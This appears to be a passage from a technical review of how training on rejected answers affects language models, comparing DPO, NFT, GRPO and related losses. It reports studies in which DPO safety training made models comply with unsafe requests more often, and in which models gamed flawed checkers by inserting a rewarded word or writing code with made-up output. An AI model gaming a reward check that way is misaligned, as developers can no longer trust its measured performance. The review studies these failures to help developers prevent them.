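The largest effect came from a robot arm that stacks objects. The dataset held 140,000 stored episodes, many of them poor, and only the first 40,000 had labels for good and bad actions. Imitating all the episodes earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted actions earned 27. Imitating everything while lowering the probability of the rejected actions earned 77, and adding the accepted ones raised this to 93. The mixture identity explains the jump. The unlabelled episodes represent the old behaviour and the rejected actions represent its failures, so subtracting the failures leaves the successes, including those that nobody labelled. Abdolmaleki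 and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, so the result doesn't indicate how large the gain would typically be.

### The losses side by side

With binary labels and balanced weights, the first training step has the same direction under all these losses and can differ only in size. The choice between them therefore depends on the available data and on how each loss behaves after that step. In the table, t is RDRO's assumed share of preferred answers, and the push is measured on an answer's log-probability.

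| Loss | Data needed | Usual use | Frozen model | Target distribution | What bounds the push on rejected samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFT | A group of scored answers per prompt | Online, in rounds | Old policy, renewed each round | Positive policy | Fades as R falls; the minimum c limits its growth as R rises |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Offline, or repeated in rounds | Starting model | π_ref · exp(s/τ), normalised | At most τ; fades as the margin between the two answers grows |
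| InfoNCA | Two or more scored answers per prompt | Offline | Starting model | π_ref · exp(s/T), normalised, at τ = 1 | At most τ; fades as the answer's share of the ratios falls to its label |
| NCA | Two or more scored answers per prompt | Offline | Starting model | As for InfoNCA, with absolute ratios fixed | At most τ/K for K answers; fades as R falls |
| KTO | One label per answer, no pairs | Offline | Starting model | No closed form | At most λ_U · τ/4; fades as R moves away from the reference point in either direction |
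| PMPO | One label per answer; one kind of label is enough | Online or offline | Old policy or starting model | Positive policy, if the KL weight is exact | Does not fade; the KL term has to balance it |
| RDRO | One label per answer, and a value for t | Offline | Starting model | Distribution of preferred answers | At most 1 − t; fades as R falls |

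## What happens to other answers when rejected ones are made less likely

Every loss in the table above lowers the probability of rejected answers. Probabilities sum to one, so other answers gain what the rejected ones lose. Most of these losses do not control which answers gain. With 0/1 rewards, the positive policy raises the accepted answers in proportion to their original probabilities, but a gradient step does not preserve those proportions.

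### Where the probability goes

The softmax function turns a model's raw token scores, z, into probabilities: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_i). The derivative of log p_k is 1 − p_k with respect to token k's score and −p_j with respect to the score of any other token j. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores to reduce log p_k therefore lowers token k's score by 1 − p_k and raises every other token's score by that token's current probability. The most likely alternative gets the largest increase in score.

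Suppose three options, X, Y and Z, have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training takes one unit step against Z. Their scores change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The first two rows of the table show the probabilities before and after this step, and the last two show the probabilities after a step against Y or X instead. Entropy, the average of −log p, is higher when probability is spread more evenly.

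| Rejected option | X | Y | Z | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (start) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Y | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| X | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

When training rejects Z, Y also loses probability, although nothing penalised it, because its score rises less than X's. If the probability Z lost had been split between X and Y in proportion to their existing probabilities, X would have 0.65 and Y 0.32. Y falls further with more training, and after five steps, X has 0.976 and Y has 0.024. By then Y has lost 0.28, which is more than the 0.10 Z started with.

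For small steps, another option gains probability only if its own probability exceeds Σp² − p_k, where the sum runs over all options and k is the rejected one. When training rejects Z, the threshold is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, so Y falls below it and loses probability. When training rejects X, the threshold is negative and both alternatives gain. Pushing down an unlikely option is therefore the harmful case, because it also takes probability from other unlikely options and gives it to the most likely one.

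Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect* and used it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. The effect is not specific to language models, since *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for a negative GRPO update, which also raises the top-ranked alternative's score the most. According to *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), the risk for reasoning models is that valid but less common lines of reasoning get almost none of the released probability, so the model stops exploring them.

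Sampling fresh answers during training provides some protection, because a model rarely samples its unlikely options. If training sampled options in proportion to their probabilities and pushed each sampled option down equally, the expected changes in the scores would cancel exactly. With a stored dataset, which another model may have written, the changes need not cancel.

### When the preferred answer falls too

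Softmax alone does not explain why preferred answers become less likely under DPO. If the preferred and rejected answers are two tokens at the same position, DPO pushes the preferred token up and the rejected token down with equal strength. Its effects on every other token's score cancel, so only these two scores change, and the preferred token must become more likely. This can fail only if the scores are linked, so that changing one also changes others.

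In a real network, the scores of different tokens are linked. The model summarises the text so far in a *hidden vector*, and each token has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of these two vectors. When training changes one token's score, it also changes the hidden vector, which affects every other token's score.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make a third answer more likely than either. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (−1, −1). This direction points partly towards "Yes", because "Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is. One full step changes the scores by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, which is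 the aim of DPO, but starting probabilities of 0.90 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" become about 0.25, 0.002 and 0.75.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in real models that the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall while the training loss also falls, which they call *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

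Their simplest test used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. They first trained three models to give the preferred token, then applied DPO. In every setting, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. Because the test used only one prompt and one-token answers, limited model capacity and interference between many training examples, which earlier explanations had blamed, are unlikely to explain these drops.

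Longer answers also depend on the hidden vectors at every position. Razin and colleagues derive a *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score from their analysis. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients were mostly positive and simplified the formula by setting them all to one.

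Computing CHES scores takes one pass over the data and no training. To test the score, "Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset. In every model, the higher a subset's scores, the more displacement it caused. Pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the product of their last hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

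### From refusals to compliance

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between the two when both or neither were refusals. The researchers then trained the models on these pairs using only the DPO loss.

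| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues found similar drops on held-out ones. Because the models already refused most requests, the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training therefore made one refusal less likely in favour of another that the model represented in nearly the same way, as with "No" and "Never". As a result, probability moved to answers that complied.

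When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates rose above their starting levels instead of falling. They adjusted the scores for length because longer rejected answers tend to score higher. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone reproduced the drop.

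Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, but much of the harm came from the way the pairs were built. A method that uses success labels would give two refusals the same r of 1, so neither NFT nor GRPO would learn anything from a group containing only refusals. DPO instead treated a slight difference in style between two refusals as a preference as strong as the one between refusing and complying. The experiment is good evidence against training on near-ties, but it does not show that every loss with a negative term weakens safety training.

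### What unlikely rejected answers do to DPO

Razin and colleagues emphasise how similar the two answers are, whereas Ren and Sutherland emphasise how unlikely the rejected one is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, tests the second explanation by tracking the model's most probable token at each position. During DPO, these top tokens kept gaining probability, while preferred, rejected and unseen answers all lost it. The gap between preferred and rejected answers kept widening, so the problem did not show in the loss. The thesis links this shift in probability to the repetitive text that models sometimes produce after long DPO training.

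Its remedy is to train on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likelier at first, so that when DPO later makes them less likely, the probability they lose spreads more widely, as when training rejected X in the table. Two AI judges compared the resulting model with one that had imitated only preferred answers. They chose it 47% of the time before DPO, but 69% and 60% of the time after four epochs of DPO. The advantage shrank to 67% and 54% after six, and both models still produced some degenerate text. The method would be risky if the rejected answers were dangerous rather than just slightly worse.

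Other proposals weaken or redirect the push against rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO reduces the weight of these pairs, but often not by enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the gradient once a rejected answer's probability falls below a threshold. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids them.

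### Does GRPO have the same problem?

GRPO samples its own answers, which should reduce squeezing, but the shared hidden vectors remain. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on maths questions. For each question, they sampled eight answers, applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. On many questions the log-probability barely rose, and on some it fell. For one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell on a significant share of the questions. They call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*. For each question, NFT's first step in each round has the same direction as GRPO's, so the result should carry over to it.

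Switching off the negative updates usually made the likelihood of correct answers rise much more, though for some questions it rose less. The negative updates did the most harm in cases where rejected answers were nearly right. One question asked how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30. A rejected answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 in the final count and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct steps along with the mistake.

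But a larger gain in log-probability did not make the model more accurate. Trained without negative updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 39.8% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Negative updates cause displacement, but they also provide a useful training signal, so removing them is a poor solution.

Deng, Ren and colleagues instead removed the penalty only from the tokens in rejected answers that, judging by their hidden vectors and prediction errors, would most reduce the likelihood of correct answers. In the single-update test, this increased the likelihood gain of correct answers on every question, and by much more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. The benefit to accuracy is less certain. Average accuracy rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for the maths model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but nearly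 all of the second gain came from one small benchmark, AMC, and scores on two of the other four fell.

Displacement appears to be more dangerous when models use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. In the run they describe in most detail, the likelihood of correct answers stagnated at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising. After that, the likelihood fell sharply, gradients exploded and training collapsed. In single-update tests from steps 120 to 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half of the questions.

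Here too, rejected answers contained good steps. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt, and GRPO penalised that search because the final answer was wrong. As answers became less likely, penalising them disturbed the model more, which made answers even less likely.

Squeezing should lower entropy, but in these runs entropy surged before the collapse. The two results are compatible because rejecting an unlikely token concentrates the distribution, while rejecting the most likely token flattens it, as the last row of the table shows. A correct search query in a failed attempt is often the model's most likely choice, so penalising it could well spread probability over worse alternatives.

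The effect of a single step is also weak evidence of where a long run will end. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* studies whole runs with a method called *endpoint probing*. The method uses the final model's answers to held-out prompts as endpoints. At earlier checkpoints, it splits each update into the part from accepted answers and the part from rejected ones. It then multiplies each part's gradient by the gradient of the loss on the endpoints to show whether that part was moving the model towards its final answers or away from them.

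The negative part behaved differently in each method:

- In a method that trains only on unwanted answers, it moved the model steadily towards the endpoints, so redistribution did determine what the model learned.
- In DPO, on prompts like the training ones, the positive part did most of the work. On related prompts from another dataset, the negative part opposed the endpoints early in training and drove the model towards them later.
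- In PPO and GRPO, it kept opposing the positive part, without a stable target of its own.

The paper takes the GRPO result as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring. This is plausible, but the measurement cannot establish it, because the endpoints are only where the model ended up, and moving away from them may be good or bad. In DPO, the negative part of the update pushed away from the endpoints early in training, and removing it during that period lowered the win rate. The findings are evidence that squeezing does not fully explain training on rejected answers, since in GRPO the accepted answers and fresh samples continually counteract it.

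### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A *reference penalty* penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. In theory, it can remove squeezing entirely. Suppose training pushes Z down with strength 1 and adds a penalty of w · KL(p_old ‖ p), computed over all three options. If w is 10, the probabilities settle at 0.667, 0.333 and 0 for Z, which is the proportional sharing that the gradient step failed to produce. This value of w is also PMPO's exact weight, one over the failure rate of 0.1. If w is 20, they settle at 0.632, 0.316 and 0.053, so the other two options keep their proportions but Z retains some probability.

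The practical evidence is weaker. Setting the weight exactly requires knowing the failure rate, and a heavy penalty slows learning. Le Roux and colleagues show that such a penalty is equivalent to shifting all the rewards upwards, so it also works by partly ignoring the rejected answers. Including a reference model in the loss is not enough either. DPO's loss includes one but constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, and the refusal rates still fell.

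*An added likelihood term* on the preferred answers, −log π(a⁺), directly opposes displacement. In the refusal experiment, adding it to DPO prevented the drop, but filtering by CHES raised refusal rates more. NFT's accepted term has a similar effect, and NCA limits displacement by fixing the size of each ratio. Deng, Li and colleagues use a selective version, which acts only when the likelihood of a whole action falls and penalises only the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse in their search experiments and improved average scores over plain GRPO by a relative 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Because plain GRPO collapsed, any stable method would look good beside it. All these terms protect only the answers in the data, so a good answer that was never sampled can still lose probability.

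*Tapered weights* limit how long the push lasts. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues, multiplies the coefficients of rejected answers, but not accepted ones, by R capped at 1. Below R = 1, this makes the objective for a rejected answer proportional to −R rather than −log R. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded if the weight can fall to zero, and unbounded if it has any positive minimum. TOPR's push fades much sooner than NFT's because R is the ratio for the whole answer, while NFT uses token-level ratios.

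Le Roux and colleagues tested the parts of this design with the same model and GSM8K questions on which the signed loss had collapsed. Removing the cap on R made little difference at their usual settings. But with 60% rejected answers and looser limits on gradient size, the uncapped version ended with 31% bad outputs, up from 12% before training, while TOPR still improved. Another variant also multiplied the accepted answers' coefficients by the capped R. When accepted answers were scarce, training made most of the stored answers less likely, including accepted ones, and only TOPR recovered.

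With the taper in place, it helped to weight rejected answers heavily. When Le Roux and colleagues varied the relative weight of accepted and rejected answers, accuracy was highest with accepted answers at 10% to 20% of the total weight. It fell markedly when their share exceeded 50%.

RIFT replaces the logarithm in the signed loss with a linear penalty for rejected answers. Liu and colleagues keep the loss −r · log π for an accepted answer with reward r. For a rejected answer, where r is negative, they use −r · π, which cannot fall below zero. The gradient of this penalty with respect to log π has size |r| · π, so it depends on the answer's current probability rather than on how much that probability has changed since sampling.

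For whole answers, this would give almost no push, since a 200-token answer with an average token probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Liu and colleagues justify the loss token by token, where it makes more sense. With r = −0.2, a rejected token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.18, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.002. RIFT therefore pushes only weakly, from the first step, on rejected tokens that are already unlikely, which is where squeezing does most harm. TOPR gives both tokens the same push at first, because R starts at 1 for each.

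After training on MATH problems, RIFT averaged 37.0% on seven maths benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 25.6% for RFT and 31.0% for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RIFT scored 48.7% and RFT 45.8%. RFT was trained at five times RIFT's learning rate, which may explain part of the gap between them. RIFT's reported 19-point advantage over RFT in the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts is unreliable, because the RFT figures for the smaller model are identical to another model's average accuracies and look like a copying error. Changing RIFT's negative reward from −0.2 to −0.8 made no clear difference. RIFT used about half as much memory as DPO because it needs no reference model.

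Tapered and linear penalties limit the size and duration of the update that makes a rejected answer less likely, but they don't change its direction. Rejecting Z with either penalty still takes probability from Y, though less, so other answers' probabilities need checking too.

### What to monitor

Reward and preference margin can both improve while displacement is under way, so a developer needs to track other quantities from the start of training:

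- The absolute log-probability of accepted answers, on a fixed set. It should include good answers left out of training, because a likelihood term does not protect those. In the search experiments, this measure was already declining while the reward still rose. A fall is a reason to read the model's new outputs, since the displacement may be benign.
- Entropy at each token. A steady fall suggests that probability is collecting on the model's favourite tokens, and a sudden rise preceded collapse in the search experiments. Answer length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant there, so they gave no warning.
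- The refusal rate on held-out unsafe prompts, measured by generating answers and classifying them. Log-probabilities of stored refusals are not a substitute, because they can fall either when the model words its refusals differently or when it starts to comply.

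## What rejected answers add: experiments on language models

In theory, rejected answers should add nothing if data is unlimited, the model is flexible enough and training runs to convergence. Under these conditions, imitating the accepted answers leads to the positive policy, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that fitting the implicit negative policy to the rejected answers leads to the same policy. If rejected answers help a real model, the benefit must come from limited data, limited model flexibility or incomplete training.

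One shortfall is that a limited sample misses some correct answers. Suppose a model gives forty answers to a question equal probability, and ten of them are correct. Eight samples would contain about two correct answers. Imitating those two takes probability from the other eight correct answers as well as from the thirty wrong ones. Penalising the six wrong samples moves probability from them to the other answers, including all ten correct ones.

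NFT also stops training on each batch early, after sixteen steps, and then samples a new one, so the loss affects how far the model gets in each round. In later rounds the model learns only from what it samples, so a loss that keeps its answers varied gives it more chances to find a correct answer to a hard question.

### NFT compared with imitation and policy gradient

Chen and colleagues tested NFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, and on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. The training set had 17,000 maths questions with integer answers, and most runs took about 5,000 gradient steps. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (all from US school competitions), MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough questions with both right and wrong answers, and raises the upper clipping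 limit.

| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO | 48.9 | not run |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not run |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | not run |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT and DAPO are too close to rank. NFT beats RFT by 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 points at 32B. At 32B, more than half of the gap comes from the two AIME exams, the hardest of the six benchmarks for these models; on AIME 2025, RFT scored 19.1% and NFT 31.5%. At 7B, however, RFT is slightly ahead on AIME 2024, and the largest gap is on AMC.

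Even so, Chen and colleagues estimate that imitating accepted answers accounts for 80% of the total gain at 32B, and learning from rejected answers for the other 20%. The same calculation from the averages in the table, with NFT as the reference, puts the share from accepted answers at 78% at 32B and 83% at 7B.

At both model sizes, entropy fell during training under RFT and rose under NFT and DAPO. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rejected answers keep the model exploring, which might explain the higher scores. They also suggest that rejected answers matter more for larger models, because the gap between RFT and NFT widened faster at 32B. This is weak evidence about size, since the smaller model was also specialised in maths and had a limit of 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

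Chen and colleagues compared a constant prompt weight with the weights 1 − r̄ and √((1 − r̄)/r̄), which make NFT's first step match those of Dr. GRPO and GRPO respectively. The last two weights performed about equally well, and both beat the constant weight, so it helps to emphasise questions that the model usually gets wrong. In a second ablation, they varied the minimum value c and found that values near zero, which allow very large penalties, lowered accuracy.

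The first ablation also complicates the main comparison, because RFT ran with a constant prompt weight while NFT used 1 − r̄. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from how the questions were weighted rather than from the rejected answers. The DPO row reports results for InfoNCA with an added likelihood term. Chen and colleagues used InfoNCA because each question had sixteen answers instead of a pair, and they added the likelihood term because InfoNCA alone was unstable.

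### Can better imitation close the gap?

Besides the comparison of RFT and GRPO described in the first section, Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT++, a stronger version of RFT. It still trains only on accepted answers but, like GRPO, multiplies each token's contribution by the likelihood ratio and clips it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score from 52.3% to 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT++ scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of rejected answers on the Qwen model therefore came from better handling of stale samples.

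RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations. Its entropy then dropped quickly, and GRPO overtook it. This fits the idea that rejected answers help mainly by keeping the model's outputs varied. A short training run can therefore make rejected answers look useless.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap when comparing GRPO with RFT on artificial counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and three runs per method. With the same 100 mixed-difficulty problems and the same number of samples, RFT raised the score from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8%. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training. He tried nine configurations of RFT on each set of problems but only one of GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers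 that RFT trained on.

GRPO gets no gradient from questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so its advantage over RFT could have come from skipping them. To test this, Chaudhry trained with both methods on only the 73 questions that the starting model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. RFT did not improve, scoring 66.9% against GRPO's 77.8%.

But this RFT drew all its samples once, from the starting model, whereas GRPO drew new ones at each of 300 steps. When Chaudhry let RFT resample in three rounds, the gap of 10.9 points shrank by 3.2. The other 7.7 points reflect both the rejected answers and GRPO's much fresher samples, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Comparisons that hold sampling fixed, such as those by Chen and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, give better estimates of what the rejected answers contribute, and these are smaller.

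### Training on rejected answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, using either only accepted answers or only rejected ones. The model sampled eight new answers per question in each round. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

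| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Accepted answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Rejected answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, accepted answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

On these MATH test problems, the model trained only on rejected answers came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 and beat it at pass@256. Training only on accepted answers made the model more accurate on a single try, but it could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model could. Entropy stayed close to its starting level with rejected answers alone, dropped sharply with accepted answers alone, and fell more gradually under GRPO.

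Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the redistribution described in the previous section, in which probability taken from a mistake moves to alternatives that were already likely under the model. This helps if those alternatives are good. The penalty also stops once the mistake no longer appears among the samples. Their objective penalises the probability itself, as RIFT does, so it has a lower bound.

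Their results on AIME 2025 show a larger gap, with a pass@256 of 53.3% for training on rejected answers alone and 43.3% for training on accepted answers alone. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is just three problems, and the MATH results are more reliable.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, was unusual because it already had a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode turned off. Training on rejected answers alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it already scored in thinking mode, while training on accepted answers alone brought no improvement. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

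#### Results on other starting models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three kinds of starting model and got three different results:

- On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind of answer alone raised the reward, but less than DAPO, which uses both.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, training on accepted answers alone taught the model to guess the answer without working it out. With rejected answers alone, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model eventually produced garbled text.
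- On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, either kind alone made reasoning worse. Only the combination improved it.

If nothing pulls the model back towards good answers, one would expect garbled text. Each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to others, and after enough rounds some of it reaches tokens that make no sense in context.

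Tang and colleagues also found that penalising likely tokens in rejected answers more heavily raised entropy, while penalising unlikely ones more heavily lowered it. This agrees with the softmax calculation in the previous section, in which rejecting an unlikely option concentrated probability on the most likely one. Whether rejected answers preserve diversity therefore depends on which tokens they contain.

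### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Whether rejected answers alone are enough seems to depend on how good the model already is at the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and on logic puzzles. They compared standard DAPO with versions that removed either the accepted or the rejected answers from its update. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles.

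| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, maths | Llama, puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Rejected answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Accepted answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Both (DAPO) | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from rejected answers alone, because removing some wrong answers helps little when nearly all the remaining answers are also wrong. If training removes wrong answers that make up a fifth of the model's probability, and the remaining answers share that fifth in proportion to their existing probabilities, a success rate of 50% rises to 62.5%, but a success rate of 1.5% rises only to 1.9%.

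In the last two rows, adding the rejected answers to the accepted ones raised Qwen's puzzle score by 18 points and Llama's by 8, but their maths scores by only 0.7 and 2.9. The rejected answers thus added most on the unfamiliar puzzle task, even though they were useless there by themselves. Studies confined to maths may therefore understate their value.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on rejected answers alone works if the model and the task are well matched, which they judge by pass@k before training. Their results only partly support this, because they class Llama on maths as a poor match, yet rejected answers alone produced a gain of 4.4 points there, compared with 6.1 for DAPO and slightly less than 4.4 for accepted answers. The clear failures are on tasks where the model almost never succeeds. Entropy does not reveal these failures, since it was also preserved on the puzzles,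 where accuracy did not improve.

### Rejected reasoning from a teacher

Developers often train a small model on reasoning written by a larger one, and usually discard the attempts that reached a wrong answer. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, tried to use them. NFT's loss does not apply to another model's failures. Their method, called REDI (reinforcement distillation), has two stages. The student first imitates 78,000 correct solutions, then trains for one pass on 53,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The loss for a pair is

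−(average log-probability per token of the correct solution) + w · (average log-probability per token of the incorrect one).

With w = 1, this is the log-likelihood with a minus sign for rejected answers. Xu, Peng and colleagues chose w = 0.8, which still leaves it without a lower bound, so its stability depends on the short training run and a suitable learning rate. At w = 1 and a high learning rate, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at about 81% and then collapsed, as both correct and incorrect solutions became less likely. Training stayed stable at the same learning rate with w = 0.8. Setting w to 0.5 or 0.2 gave lower peak accuracy.

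The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After three passes over the correct solutions, it averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks. Training it further from that point raised the average to 48.3% with REDI, 47.7% with w = 1 and 47.2% with DPO. The three methods differ by 0.5 to 1.1 points, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint. Imitation alone could also still improve the three-pass model, since two more passes raised its average to 45.8%. Imitation had levelled off by then, so applying REDI after five passes gives a fairer estimate of its benefit, a rise from 45.8% to 49.5%. That is slightly above the 48.6% of DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, which trained on 800,000 examples.

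Failed solutions can also be useful as examples to copy. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised training on a teacher's incorrect reasoning consistently improved Qwen2.5-7B and 32B over their starting points. A long solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct steps, and a base model can learn its style of reasoning. This may be another reason why penalising such solutions at full strength does harm.

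The source of the failures also matters when a model produces too few of its own. As a model improves, more groups contain no failure, and GRPO learns nothing from them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial failures to these groups, constructed in three ways. All three restored the variation in reward, but having the model write a complete failed solution worked best on average for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

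These studies differ on how heavily to weight rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues gave them ten times the weight of accepted ones, Tang and colleagues got their best validation result at twice the weight, and Xu, Peng and colleagues needed less than equal weight for REDI. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the type of penalty. The first two groups sampled new answers throughout training and used bounded objectives, while REDI applies an unbounded penalty to stored data. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, described in the previous section, supports this explanation. It reused stored answers but tapered the penalty, and it worked best with most of the weight on rejected answers.

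### When only the rejections are reliable

In the experiments so far, the checker was nearly always right. Many real checkers make mistakes, and accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added flaws to a checker for arithmetic problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a version of GRPO. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker.

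Wrong answers that the checker accepted had lasting effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to use the word and accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", they learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed to near zero. The checker's error rate before training did not predict whether accuracy would level off or collapse.

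*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that can reliably detect some failures but cannot confirm a success. For example, a program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have a bug. With Qwen3-4B before training, 21% of accepted answers were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO, both sets of programming problems, and 73% were wrong on a set of logic puzzles. Every rejected answer on all three sets was wrong. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad maths problems, 96% of those it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

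Their method, NOPO, therefore never raises the probability of an accepted answer directly. For each rejected answer, the loss is

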